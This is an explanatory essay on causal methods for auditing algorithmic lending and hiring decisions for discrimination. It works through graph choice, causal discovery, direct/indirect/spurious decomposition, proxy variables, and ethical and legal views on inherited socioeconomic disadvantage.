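An auditor who leaves out where people live can miss part of the effect of socioeconomic background. Suppose a risk score adds 20 points for a low income and 10 for living in a deprived area. Suppose also that jobs are scarce in deprived areas, so 60% of people there have low incomes, compared with 20% elsewhere. Living in a deprived area then adds 10 + 20 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 18 points on average. An auditor who removes only the effect of individual income removes 8 of these points and leaves 10. Mhasawade and Chunara call the remainder residual unfairness.

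A study in Baltimore suggests how much leaving place out of a graph can matter. As Nuru-Jeter and colleagues describe it, the researchers chose two neighbouring census tracts where Black and white residents had similar incomes and rates of finishing high school. They found no racial differences in health, with both groups having the same high rates of adverse health events. Two tracts are thin evidence about a country, but one would expect this result if part of the usual racial gap came from living in different places. An analysis based on a graph with no variable for place would attribute that part to race.

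The arrows between people and places can also form a cycle. Residents' incomes determine the neighbourhood's average income, which affects local schools, which affect incomes. Mhasawade and Chunara state that their method fails if individual income affects the neighbourhood variable in this way. The lender has this problem because its graph has an arrow from background to district, but Bakker and colleagues' finding that where people grow up affects their later credit records supports an arrow in the other direction.

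An auditor can often remove the cycle between neighbourhood and income by specifying when each variable is measured, so that childhood neighbourhood affects adult income and adult income affects present neighbourhood. This requires an address history, but a lender's application form may record only the current address.

### Is poverty a part of race?

All of these graphs represent race and poverty as separate variables, with an arrow between them. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist, argues that this is a mistake about what race is.

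The argument starts with the arrow A → S, which implies that someone could, at least in imagination, change A alone and trace the effect on S. The graph must therefore be modular, meaning that each mechanism can be changed separately without changing what the variables mean. But if race is a social category made up of practices, institutions and expectations, then exclusion from good schools and good jobs is part of what it is to be Black in the United States. If someone changed A and left all of this the same, they would be changing something other than race in the ordinary sense, perhaps only skin colour. On this view, the lender's auditor went wrong before choosing between 0 and 25 points, because both answers assume that A and S are separate.

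The philosopher Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to sex in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), and use religion to make it more intuitive. A person's beliefs and practices make up their religious status, rather than resulting from it the way a cough results from a cold.

Hu's essay in Phenomenal World, *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), describes Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To test a hiring decision for fairness using a counterfactual, the auditor needs to know what Jamal would have been like if he were white. He might be a white student at the same school with the same 3.7. He might have a 3.9 there, adjusting for the school's average racial gap, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby, adjusting for the national gap. All of these gaps are real, and no causal fact determines which one to use. Hu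 concludes that people first judge which inequalities are wrong and then draw the diagram to match, but allows that drawing one might help public debate.

Researchers most commonly reply by changing the variable from race to somebody's perception of race. In the best-known experiments, they send employers identical CVs under names that suggest different races, so that only the employer's perception of race varies. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this focus on perception as the predominant view in causal inference, and question whether the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. The reply is of little use for an automated system in any case. The lender's rule has no input for race, so the effect of perceived race on it is zero by construction, but the refusal rates still differ, at 65% and 40%.

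Another reply is to treat race as a bundle of components, such as neighbourhood, schooling and income, and put each on the graph. This suits an audit of background quite well, because S is then one of the components and the disputed arrow between A and S disappears. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers measure the racism that people and institutions practise, instead of using race as a stand-in for many unmeasured things.

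VanderWeele and Robinson imagine changing socioeconomic status without changing race. Kohler-Hausmann could answer that if poverty is part of race, equalising poverty changes race too. But the prediction that refusals in the A=1 group would fall to 40% doesn't depend on who is right.

According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace causal diagrams with constitutive ones, which show the practices, beliefs and relations that make up a category. People could then argue about which of those practices are discriminatory. Such a diagram can inform a moral argument, but an auditor can't use it to calculate how refusals would change if the lender changed its rule.

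The objection seems strongest against statements of the form "ethnicity causes so many points of this gap". It is much weaker when S is the protected characteristic, because a change in a family's income is easy to imagine and governments make such changes. Some of the objection may still apply. If class includes accent, manners and expectations as well as money, an auditor should say which of these S measures.

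### Can data choose the graph?

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs without loops. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives this number as a reason not to rely on drawing the graph by hand. The alternative is causal discovery, in which an algorithm searches for graphs that fit the data.

Discovery algorithms can recognise a collider from its pattern in the data, but they can't tell a chain from a fork because the two are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same pattern of association and independence. For three variables in a row, A – S – D, the equivalent graphs are A → S → D, A ← S ← D and A ← S → D. The second is impossible because a loan decision comes too late to affect anyone's childhood. The other two are the mediator and confounder graphs from the lender's audit.

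The PC algorithm, named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes a line if adjusting for some of the other variables makes the pair unassociated, then adds arrowheads where it finds colliders. FCI extends PC to allow for unrecorded common causes, so it leaves more arrowheads undecided. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rises with fit and falls with complexity.

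More data often doesn't reveal which way every arrow points. Binkytė and colleagues generated 100,000 records from a known graph with six variables and seven arrows. The algorithms PC, FCI and GES each oriented four arrows correctly and left three undirected. No sample size would have changed that, because reversing some of the arrows and adjusting the numbers on them gives exactly the same distribution of data. Another algorithm, LiNGAM, recovered the whole graph, but only when the random noise in the data did not follow a bell curve. It also needs continuous variables, which rules it out for most audit files because they contain yes-or-no answers and categories.

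The direction chosen for the undecided arrows can change the audit's conclusion. On the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues estimated the total effect of race on reoffending at 5 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the graph. In graphs from PC, reversing only the arrow between race and age turned an indirect effect of 9.6 points against non-white defendants into one of 6.4 points in their favour. Neither direction makes much sense, since a person's race and age don't cause each other. An association between the two in court data more plausibly reflects who lives in the county and whom the police arrest there. So before running any algorithm, the auditor needs to note how people came to be in the data.

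Valério and colleagues account for uncertainty about the graph by repeating the fairness test on many graphs instead of picking one. They draw repeated random samples from the data, run a discovery algorithm on each, and test every graph it finds along with all equivalent graphs. The test measures how many people would get a different prediction if their protected attribute were different. An auditor can restrict the search using whatever seems certain, such as the order of events, and report the range of results.

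Valério and colleagues tested a classifier on 1,000 simulated people. The classifier used two inputs, X₁ and X₂, but not the protected attribute. With no restrictions on the graph, switching the attribute changed the outcome for 20.5% of the people who had received a negative prediction (95% range 0 to 60%). When they required the attribute to come before the inputs, the figure was 57.9% (range 50% to 66.7%). When they instead ruled out an arrow from the attribute to X₁, it was 0.4%. The data and the classifier were the same each time. An auditor could choose the assumption that gives the verdict they want, which is a good reason to publish results under all of them.

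They also tested three classifiers on the COMPAS data, none of which had race as an input. When race, age and sex were placed first in the time order, between 26.5% and 42.2% of white defendants with a favourable prediction would have got an unfavourable one had they been Black. The ranges around these figures were narrow. On Adult, a set of US census records, the audit's results tended to indicate no discrimination against women, but with high uncertainty. After they added a time order, the audit found discrimination with high confidence.

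The certainty of these results is somewhat suspect when the question is about background, because Valério and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables, and the COMPAS file does not record defendants' family circumstances. They also impose a time order in which nothing can affect race or share a cause with it. If history has linked race with poverty, and poverty leads to juvenile convictions, their method counts the whole resulting association between race and juvenile convictions as an effect of race. The equivalent in the lender's audit would be to assume the graph that gives 25 points and then report a narrow range around 25.

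### Causal Cards

Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, applied PC, GES and FCI to the Adult data to see which protected attributes the algorithms would connect to income. PC drew an arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES drew a much sparser graph that kept the direct arrow from sex but had no path from race to income. FCI left nearly everything undecided, and marital status was the only attribute with a fully directed path to income.

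Zanna and colleagues would conclude from the GES result only that GES found no path from race to income among these variables. Someone who had run only GES might have gone further and reported that race doesn't affect income. The file contains nothing on inherited wealth, unequal schooling or discrimination by employers, so the algorithms could not have found paths through them.

The same algorithm can produce different graphs from the same dataset. Binkytė and colleagues also ran PC and GES on the Adult data with fewer variables and a time order, and neither algorithm drew a direct arrow between sex and income. Whether the graph showed a "direct effect of sex" therefore depended on which columns the researchers kept and what they assumed about time.

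Zanna and colleagues conclude that institutions should give a causal claim only as much authority as the evidence supports. They propose a six-part document, called a Causal Card, to keep the doubts about a claim attached to it as it passes from analysts to managers and regulators. For the lender, with A as ethnicity, a card might look like this:

| Part of the card | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision and claim | A postcode rule for loans. Claim: an applicant's ethnicity affects refusal. |
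| Graphs considered | A → S → X → D, and a graph in which the parents' ethnicity affects both A and S |
| Assumptions and omissions | S covers parents' jobs only. No record of family wealth or of discrimination by landlords. |
| Stability of the finding | 25 points on one graph, 0 on the other |
| Status of the claim | Unresolved |
| Response | No finding for or against ethnic discrimination. The lender tests replacements for postcode. |

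The status applies to a single claim rather than the whole graph, and can be "stable", "assumption-sensitive" or "unresolved". On the same graphs, the claim that refusals would be equal if both groups had the same share of poor applicants would be stable. The last part records what the institution chose to do, which Zanna and colleagues want to keep separate from what the analysis established. A lender may have good reason to drop postcode even though the claim about ethnicity is unresolved, particularly if the possible harm is serious and a replacement costs little. Zanna and colleagues also warn against treating a failure to find unfairness on one graph as proof that a system is fair.

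Nobody has yet shown that the cards work. Zanna and colleagues did not test them with auditors or managers, and they offer no general rule for deciding which rival graphs are plausible enough to list. Without one, a lender could avoid a finding by listing an improbable graph and declaring the matter unresolved. They acknowledge this risk, noting that institutions may emphasize uncertainty to delay a remedy and downplay it to get a system approved.

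## Splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious parts

An auditor who has chosen a graph can use it to calculate how much of a disparity comes from each kind of path. Suppose another lender receives the same 1,000 applications. The protected attribute A is again a disability that began in adulthood. It is more common among people who grew up poor, so background (S) is a confounder. The disability also interrupts careers. Whatever their background, 50% of applicants with the disability have a gap in their work record (W=1), compared with 30% of those without it.

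This lender's system uses more inputs than postcode, and its refusals follow a simple formula:

P(refusal) = 0.10 + 0.05A + 0.20W + 0.30S

Everyone has at least a 10% chance of refusal. The disability itself adds 5 percentage points, a gap in the work record adds 20, and a poor background adds 30. The lender has no record of background, so the 30 points come from inputs that stand in for it, such as postcode. The auditor knows background (S) from the survey.

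| | Poor background | Other background | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A=1 | 300 people, 165 refusals | 100 people, 25 refusals | 400 people, 190 refusals (47.5%) |
| A=0 | 200 people, 92 refusals | 400 people, 64 refusals | 600 people, 156 refusals (26%) |

The gap between the groups is 21.5 points. The auditor wants to know how much of it the disability causes, and by what route.

### The standard fairness model

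In 2018 Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim proposed splitting a disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) restates this split. Plečko and Bareinboim built an audit method on it, using one template graph that they call the standard fairness model. The template sorts variables into the protected attribute (A), confounders (S), mediators (W) and the decision (D). Arrows run from A and S to both W and D, and from W to D. A and S may be associated for any reason except that A affects S.

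Each group can hold many variables, like Chikahara's clusters. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows inside a group do not change the average effects.

The auditor still has to put each variable in the right group. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as a typical confounder, which is doubtful if A is ethnicity and landlords discriminate, because ethnicity then affects where people live. Similarly, if A affected S, background would be a mediator, and its share of the gap would count as indirect rather than spurious.

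### Defining the three effects

The spurious effect is the gap that would remain if nobody in the A=1 group had ever developed the disability. The lender would no longer penalise them for it, and their work records would be as complete as other people's. But they would still have grown up poorer on average, so the lender would still refuse more of them.

The direct and indirect effects make up the rest of the gap. The direct effect is how much the disability would change refusals if people kept the work records they would have had without it. The indirect effect is the further change in refusals that comes from the change in their work records.

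In symbols, D(0) is the decision a person would get if somebody set A to 0, and D(1) is the decision with A set to 1. W(0) is the work record the person would have with A set to 0. D(1, W(0)) is then the decision about someone who has the disability but has the work record they would have had without it. The three effects are:

Indirect = P(D(1)=1 | A=1) − P(D(1, W(0))=1 | A=1)

Direct = P(D(1, W(0))=1 | A=1) − P(D(0)=1 | A=1)

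Spurious = P(D(0)=1 | A=1) − P(D(0)=1 | A=0)

The condition after the bar identifies the people, and the brackets after D show what the auditor imagines about them. People with A=1 already have the disability, so D(1) is the decision they actually got. Likewise, D(0) is the actual decision for people with A=0. Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the raw gap, P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1 | A=0).

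The indirect and direct lines add up to P(D(1)=1 | A=1) − P(D(0)=1 | A=1), the effect of A within the group A=1. So the raw gap equals that effect plus the spurious effect.

For the lender, each step changes one term of the refusal formula:

| Whose refusals | Refusal rate | Drop from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disability, as they are | 10 + 5 + 10 + 22.5 = 47.5% | |
| The same people, with the work records they would have had without it | 10 + 5 + 6 + 22.5 = 43.5% | 4 points, indirect |
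| The same people, without the disability | 10 + 0 + 6 + 22.5 = 38.5% | 5 points, direct |
| People who don't have the disability | 10 + 0 + 6 + 10 = 26% | 12.5 points, spurious |

The disability therefore causes 9 of the 21.5 points. The other 12.5 arise because 75% of people with the disability grew up poor, compared with a third of those without it.

### Estimating the effects from records

Nobody can observe how the lender would have treated a disabled applicant without the disability. If the auditor has recorded S, applicants of the same background who don't have the disability can take that person's place:

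Spurious = Σₛ P(D=1 | A=0, s) [P(s | A=1) − P(s | A=0)]

Among applicants without the disability, the lender refuses 46% of those from poor backgrounds and 16% of the others. The share of applicants from poor backgrounds is 41.7 percentage points higher in the A=1 group, so the formula gives a spurious part of (0.46 − 0.16) × 0.417 = 0.125. The formula doesn't use work records, so an auditor who knows nothing about the mediators can still separate the spurious part from the effect of A.

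Splitting that effect further does require the mediators:

Direct = Σₛ Σ_w [P(D=1 | A=1, s, w) − P(D=1 | A=0, s, w)] P(w | A=0, s) P(s | A=1)

The term in square brackets compares people with the same background and work record but different values of A. The weights match the mix of backgrounds in the A=1 group and the work records that group would have had without the disability. The indirect effect is the rest of the gap.

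The spurious formula assumes that A doesn't affect S, and that S includes every common cause of A and the decision. It also requires that every level of background found among people with the disability also occurs among people without it. The direct formula also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both A and W, or both W and D. When assumptions like these fail, the data and the graph may no longer identify the effects. Rho and colleagues describe this as common in practice, so they calculate bounds on the effects instead and try this on the COMPAS risk score.

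Plečko and Bareinboim call their audit procedure the Fairness Cookbook. The auditor sorts the variables into the template's groups, then calculates each effect with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sample. An interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of that effect. For the lender's 1,000 applicants, the interval around the direct effect would extend roughly 6 points either way, so an audit of this size could easily miss a real direct effect of 5 points.

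Plečko and Bareinboim provide a free R package for the calculations, and Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents a free Python library.

### What an auditor can do with each part

An auditor who finds a direct effect of 5 points should check whether the system's inputs include the disability or a close proxy, such as income from a disability benefit. "Direct" only means that the effect doesn't pass through any mediator the auditor has recorded. If the benefit were added to W, the same 5 points could move into the indirect part. If the system has no input for A, a direct effect means that the auditor has missed a mediator or a confounder.

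The direct effect is also the part most open to Hu's objection to changing race alone. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) contrasts that objection with Pearl's view that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. That question is easier to answer for a disability that began in adulthood, because the same person has lived with and without it.

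For the 4 indirect points, the auditor needs to know whether gaps in a work record predict default, and whether they still do when illness caused the gap. If they don't, the lender could ignore those gaps. Deleting the input and refitting the model might achieve less, because other inputs associated with work records would take over some of its weight.

The 12.5 spurious points would remain after both changes, because they come from the inputs that reflect socioeconomic background. The auditor would have to check whether postcode affects repayment or only stands in for how people grew up.

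The spurious part of the gap can still be a real problem, because "spurious" only means that A doesn't cause it. The lender refuses 50 more people with the disability than it would if their group had the other group's mix of backgrounds. If the audit treats S as the protected characteristic, the same formula gives a 30-point effect of growing up poor. An auditor who reports that most of the disability gap is spurious should also report that background has a large effect.

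Plečko and Bareinboim give an example of a spurious effect that may be unfair even though there is no raw gap. A company uses a test to hire accountants. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. But women tend to leave the profession early, so the female candidates are younger. They gain 14 points from doing better at a given age and lose 14 from being younger, so men and women are hired at equal rates. The loss might be acceptable if the women who left had chosen other careers, but with the same hiring data, it could reasonably count as unfair if the profession drove them out.

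### An invented hiring audit

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, apply this kind of analysis to a simulated version of the hiring example in which background affects both political belief and selection. A=1 for liberal candidates and A=0 for conservative ones. There are now two mediators, because political belief affects how much community service people do and whether they live in a city, and the employer considers both.

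The employer hires 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives. The analysis gives these figures for the effect of being liberal on the chance of being hired:

| Quantity | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw gap | −0.084 |
| Total effect | +0.027 |
| Direct effect | −0.117 |
| Indirect effect through community service | +0.135 |
| Indirect effect through address | +0.027 |

On these figures, the employer penalizes liberals by nearly 12 points for their politics, but they more than make up for it, mostly by doing more community service. The total effect, which is the average change in hiring if everyone were liberal instead of conservative, is therefore slightly positive. Background would account for the remaining −0.111 of the raw gap. An auditor who looked only at the total effect would report a small advantage for liberals and miss the direct penalty.

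The equations printed in the appendix can't produce this pattern. Equation B.1 assigns political belief as if by a fair coin toss and draws background separately from a bell curve. Belief and background would then be unrelated, so background would not confound anything, and the raw gap would equal the total effect apart from chance. Binkyte and colleagues write in the same appendix that belief is correlated with background, so the equation is probably a misprint and the simulation probably linked the two. The example still illustrates how confounding can give a raw gap and a total effect opposite signs.

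### Comparing an algorithm with past human decisions

An organisation accused of using a biased algorithm may reply that its staff were just as biased before. Binkyte and colleagues propose to test this by estimating the total effect of the protected attribute A on past human decisions and on the algorithm's predictions, then subtracting the first estimate from the second. The auditor needs records of the human decisions, A and the confounders, but doesn't need access to the algorithm's internal workings.

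They name the possible results. The algorithm "matches" the human decisions if the two effects are equal. It "amplifies" or "mitigates" the human effect if its own has the same sign but is larger or smaller, and "reverses" it if the sign is opposite. There are also names for cases in which one or both effects are zero. They try the comparison on four predictors for the hiring example:

| Decision-maker | Inputs listed in the appendix | Total effect of being liberal | Result |
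| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past human decisions | belief, background, service, address | +0.0265 | |
| Matched predictor | the same four | +0.0265 | match |
| Proxy-heavy predictor | belief, address | −0.0842 | reversal |
| Biased predictor | belief, address, with an extra penalty for liberals | −0.2187 | reversal |
| Fairer predictor | background, service | +0.0811 | amplification |

In the main text, Binkyte and colleagues state that all four predictors leave out political belief, and they present the proxy-heavy one as evidence that a proxy can do harm even when belief is excluded. But the appendix includes belief in every predictor except the fairer one. Omitted-variable bias is a more likely explanation for the reversal. The proxy-heavy predictor uses belief but not background as an input, and its effect of −0.0842 is the same as the raw gap. It seems to have attributed the effect of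 background to belief. If so, a spurious association in the human decisions became a real penalty for being liberal once an algorithm had learned it.

The fairer predictor shows that "amplification" need not mean more harm. It does not use belief, so it drops the direct penalty but keeps the advantage from community service. Binkyte and colleagues allow that one could see this as a correction or as overcompensation.

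The comparison also misses changes in the effect of background, because a total effect leaves out the spurious part. Suppose the lender's loan officers used to add 15 points for a poor background, where the system now adds 30, but treated disability and work records exactly as the system does. The total effect of the disability is 9 points in both cases, so the result is a "match", even though the raw gap has grown from 15.25 points to 21.5. To detect the change, the auditor would have to compare the effects of S, which have doubled from 15 points to 30.

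### Interactions

The part of the lender's disparity caused by the disability divides into direct and indirect effects in only one way, because each term of the lender's formula adds the same amount for everyone. Suppose a gap in the work record instead adds 30 points for people with the disability and still adds 20 for the others. The disability now causes 14 points of the disparity. If the auditor calculates the direct effect using the work records people with the disability would have had without it, the direct effect is 5 + 10 × 0.3 = 8 points and the indirect effect is 6. If the auditor uses their actual work records, the direct effect is 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 points and the indirect effect is 4.

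Both answers are valid, because two of the points arise only when the extra penalty and the extra gaps in work records occur together, so they don't belong to either path alone. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two versions, which gives 9 and 5. This treats the paths evenly, but an auditor should report both versions if the conclusion depends on the choice. An interaction between A and S creates a similar problem for the spurious part. If a poor background added 40 points for people with the disability and 30 for the others, the spurious effect would be 12.5 points when calculated with A=0 and 16.7 with A=1.

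Interactions also explain why the direct and indirect effects in the hiring audit add up to +0.045, while the total effect is +0.027. Binkyte and colleagues calculate each indirect effect with belief set to conservative and the other mediator left as it would be for a conservative, so the effects need not add up to the total. Their hiring model is a logistic regression, in which the effect of one variable on the probability of being hired depends on the values of the others.

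An average can even hide an effect completely. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a start-up favours men by 20 points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. The Fairness Cookbook therefore tells auditors who find no direct effect overall to repeat the test at each level of the confounders. An auditor of the lender would run the test once for applicants from poor backgrounds and once for the rest.

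### Several mediators

Auditors often want a separate figure for each mediator, because they may accept one and object to another. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court ruling that allows COMPAS to use prior offences and the severity of the charge but not juvenile offences. They estimate that race has an indirect effect of 5.7 points through all three together, so applying the ruling would require separating the part that passes through juvenile offences.

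Dividing the effect is difficult when one mediator affects another. Suppose the lender also uses credit scores, and that time out of work lowers them. To isolate the effect that passes through the work record but not the credit score, the auditor must imagine an applicant whose work record shows the effects of the disability but whose credit score reflects the work record they would have had without it. That requires knowing both work records for the same person, and each person has only one. Binkyte and colleagues note that mediators in fairness audits often depend on each other like this, as when social status affects education. Auditors usually treat the linked mediators as a group instead and report one indirect effect for all of them.

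### Hidden causes of the mediator and the decision

An unrecorded variable that affects both W and D can lead an auditor to find direct and indirect effects that don't exist. For simplicity, suppose background plays no part. The lender ignores both the disability and work records, but refuses 50% of applicants from towns that have lost a large employer and 10% of all others. The auditor doesn't know that the lender uses this input. In each group, 20% of applicants come from such towns, so the lender refuses 18% of each group.

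Everyone from these towns has a gap in their work record. Among other applicants, half of those with the disability have a gap, and none of those without it do. The work record is a collider because both the disability and the closure affect it. Among people with a gap, all those without the disability come from a town with a closure, and the lender refuses 50% of them. Only a third of people with both a gap and the disability come from such a town, and the lender refuses 23.3% of the whole group. Among people with no gap, the lender refuses 10% of those with the disability and 10% of those without it.

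The direct formula gives 0.2 × (0.233 − 0.50), or −5.3 points, which leaves an indirect effect of +5.3. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the lender favours disabled applicants and that its use of work records cancels this out. The total effect of zero is still correct, because calculating it doesn't involve comparing people with equal work records.

An auditor of an automated system can avoid this mistake by obtaining every input. A hidden cause can affect the decision only through the inputs, so a complete list of them will include the closures. This method doesn't work for past human decisions, because loan officers may have reacted to things that nobody wrote down.

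## Which paths count as unfair, in ethics and in law

The disability audit split a gap of 21.5 points into direct, indirect and spurious parts, but this calculation does not establish whether any of them is unfair. Somebody has to decide whether a lender may penalise applicants for gaps in their work record or for growing up poor. Philosophers disagree about such judgements, and laws on them differ between countries.

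### Two labels for one input

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proposes that auditors mark these judgements on the graph. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute affects in a way the auditor accepts as non-discriminatory. A proxy variable is one that the attribute affects but that the auditor thinks should not influence the decision.

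Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a missed payment on their credit history, and 60% of applicants from poor backgrounds have one, compared with 20% of the others. The auditor treats background (S) as the protected characteristic, so the graph is S → X → D, where X is credit history and D is the lender's decision. If the auditor labels credit history as resolving, then credit history blocks the only path from background to the decision, and the 40-point gap in refusals is acceptable. If the auditor labels it as a proxy, the same gap is discrimination, because setting X to a different value changes the decision.

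Either label is defensible. A missed payment is something the applicant did, and it concerns exactly what the lender wants to know. But Bakker and colleagues found that credit records also depend partly on where people grew up, which nobody chooses.

Kilbertus and colleagues also describe two starting points for an audit. From the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the attribute to the decision is a problem unless a resolving variable blocks it. From the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

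| Label on credit history | Skeptic viewpoint | Benevolent viewpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolving | fair | fair |
| Proxy | unfair | unfair |
| None | unfair | fair |

The viewpoints differ only on inputs that nobody has labelled. In a model with hundreds of inputs, that could be most of them.

Statistics can't replace the labels or the graph. Demographic parity (equal approval rates in each group), equalized odds (equal approval rates among people with the same outcome) and many other fairness tests use only the recorded data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no such test can determine in general whether a predictor has an unresolved path from the attribute, because different graphs can generate the same data. This holds even after the auditor has chosen the resolving variables.

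### Removing a proxy

Deleting a proxy from the inputs is enough if the proxy doesn't affect any other input. Suppose the auditor labels postcode a proxy, and living in the flagged district causes two extra missed payments, perhaps because transport there is expensive. If a lender deletes postcode but adds 5 points to a risk score for each missed payment, living in the district still adds 10 points.

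To remove postcode's influence, the lender has to keep it as an input and subtract those 10 points. In general, if a proxy raises another input by β and that input has a weight of λ in the model, the proxy's weight must be −λβ.

The lender has to get β from a causal analysis. If residents average three more missed payments than other people, but one of the three comes from their poorer backgrounds, the right correction is still 10 points. A lender that used the raw difference would subtract 15.

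Both labels apply only to variables that the protected attribute affects. If postcode is linked to disability only because background affects both, it is not a proxy for disability in this sense, however well it predicts who is disabled. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, point out that other researchers use a purely statistical definition, under which postcode would be a proxy.

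The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define an input as a proxy for a characteristic if it predicts the outcome because the characteristic affects the outcome. By this definition, a postcode that predicts default only because background affects both is a clear proxy for background, but not for disability.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness makes no exception for resolving variables. It treats every path from the attribute to the decision as unfair unless the paths cancel out, as they did in the red car premium.

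This is a demanding standard. At the University of California, Berkeley, women once had a lower overall admission rate than men because they tended to apply to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, their rate was slightly higher than men's. A woman who would have applied to a different department had she been a man would have had a different chance of admission, so the process fails the standard even if every department was impartial. Binkyte and colleagues call the Berkeley case confounding, but department is a mediator because sex affects which department people choose. Accepting that path as fair means judging that the university is not responsible for where women applied.

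Path-specific fairness lets the auditor make that judgement for each path. Suppose growing up poor raises an applicant's chance of refusal by 20 points. Of these, 8 come from missed payments and 12 from having a short credit file, since better-off parents can add a child to an old account. If the auditor accepts the path through missed payments, the unfair part is

P(D=1, with S=1 for file length and S=0 for everything else) − P(D=1, with S=0 throughout) = 12 points

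Counterfactual fairness would require the lender to remove all 20. The path-specific version also does not require a single label for the whole credit history. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that a full treatment would require judging every path, but they call this tedious in practice and offer their labels as a shortcut.

None of these standards covers spurious effects. The lender in the disability audit could pass a counterfactual test for disability and still refuse disabled people far more often than others, because they are more likely to have grown up poor. To object to that difference, an auditor needs a reason to object to the effect of background itself.

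### Three views of inherited disadvantage

Luck egalitarians hold that people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of their bad luck. Nobody chooses their parents, so on this view a lender shouldn't charge anyone more for having poor parents. But background also affects choices. An applicant may have missed payments at 22 because her parents had no savings to lend her.

The economist John Roemer proposes comparing people with others from the same background. An applicant who grew up poor and has a better payment record than 70% of that group would count as equal to a better-off applicant with a better record than 70% of their own group. This requires a record of S, and it means approving some people who are more likely to default than others the lender refuses. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the whole approach, partly because institutions would have to pry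 into people's lives to decide which of their troubles were their own fault.

Insurers tend to defend a different principle, actuarial fairness, under which each person should pay the expected cost of their own risk. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost £100 a year and half cost £300. At a flat price of £200, the first half pay twice what they cost. If they leave for a cheaper insurer, the rest will have to pay £300 anyway.

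The best reply is that nobody observes a person's own risk. An insurer or lender sees only the average for the group it has put them in, which is how the first lender overestimated the risk of better-off people in the flagged district. The principle would also justify a surcharge for growing up poor, as would the defence of postcode on accuracy alone. Low-risk customers will not necessarily leave either, because they have nowhere cheaper to go if cover is compulsory and every insurer has to ignore the same input. The EU's Court of Justice ended sex-based premiums in a 2011 ruling, and insurers in the EU still sell policies.

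The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that people have a duty not to compound injustice, which means not taking the effects of an earlier wrong as a reason to make the victim worse off. For example, an insurer compounds injustice if it charges a woman more for life insurance because her husband beats her. The higher premium accurately reflects her risk, but it adds to the harm he has done her.

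To apply Hellman's duty to avoid compounding injustice to poverty, someone has to show that the poverty was unjust and not only unlucky. A lender that ignores a real risk passes the cost on to other borrowers, some of them just as poor, and a loan that ends in default can hurt the person who took it out. Hellman treats the duty as one reason among several, so these harms can outweigh it.

| View | Postcode only stands in for background | Postcode itself raises risk |
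| --- | --- | --- |
| People answer only for what they control | unfair | fair to people who could have moved |
| Decisions should follow risk | fair | fair |
| Nobody should compound injustice | unfair if the poverty was unjust | unfair if injustice limited where people could live |

Someone who holds the risk view does not need a causal graph as long as the label is accurate, which may be part of why the view appeals to insurers.

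### Where the law protects background

Lawyers in Europe distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. As Weerts and colleagues explain, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, which EU law almost never allows, whatever the intention. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

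A neutral-looking input can lead to direct discrimination if it is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice has held that pregnancy is linked to sex in this way. Postcode will rarely meet that test for ethnicity, because most postcodes contain people of several ethnicities. A claim about postcode is therefore usually one of indirect discrimination, unless the law protects residence itself.

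French law protects some characteristics tied to socioeconomic background. Parliament added place of residence to the list of protected characteristics in 2014. In 2016 it added vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation, if that situation is apparent or known to whoever discriminates. A lender that refuses a whole district openly uses a protected characteristic, but a claim about economic vulnerability is harder to bring against a lender that never asked about it. Suppliers of goods and services can also try to justify some differences in treatment.

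Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination based on "social condition". Tribunals have read this as a person's standing in society, judged by income, occupation and education. It is close to S, but describes the person's present circumstances more than their childhood. The Charter lets insurers use age, sex and civil status as risk factors if actuarial data support them, but this exemption doesn't cover social condition.

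Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include social origin, property and birth. It binds states, so it is more useful against a benefit office than a private lender, and a claimant can rely on it only where another Convention right is at stake. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar list and binds EU institutions, as well as member states when they apply EU law. The EU directives that bind private lenders cover race and sex but not socioeconomic background.

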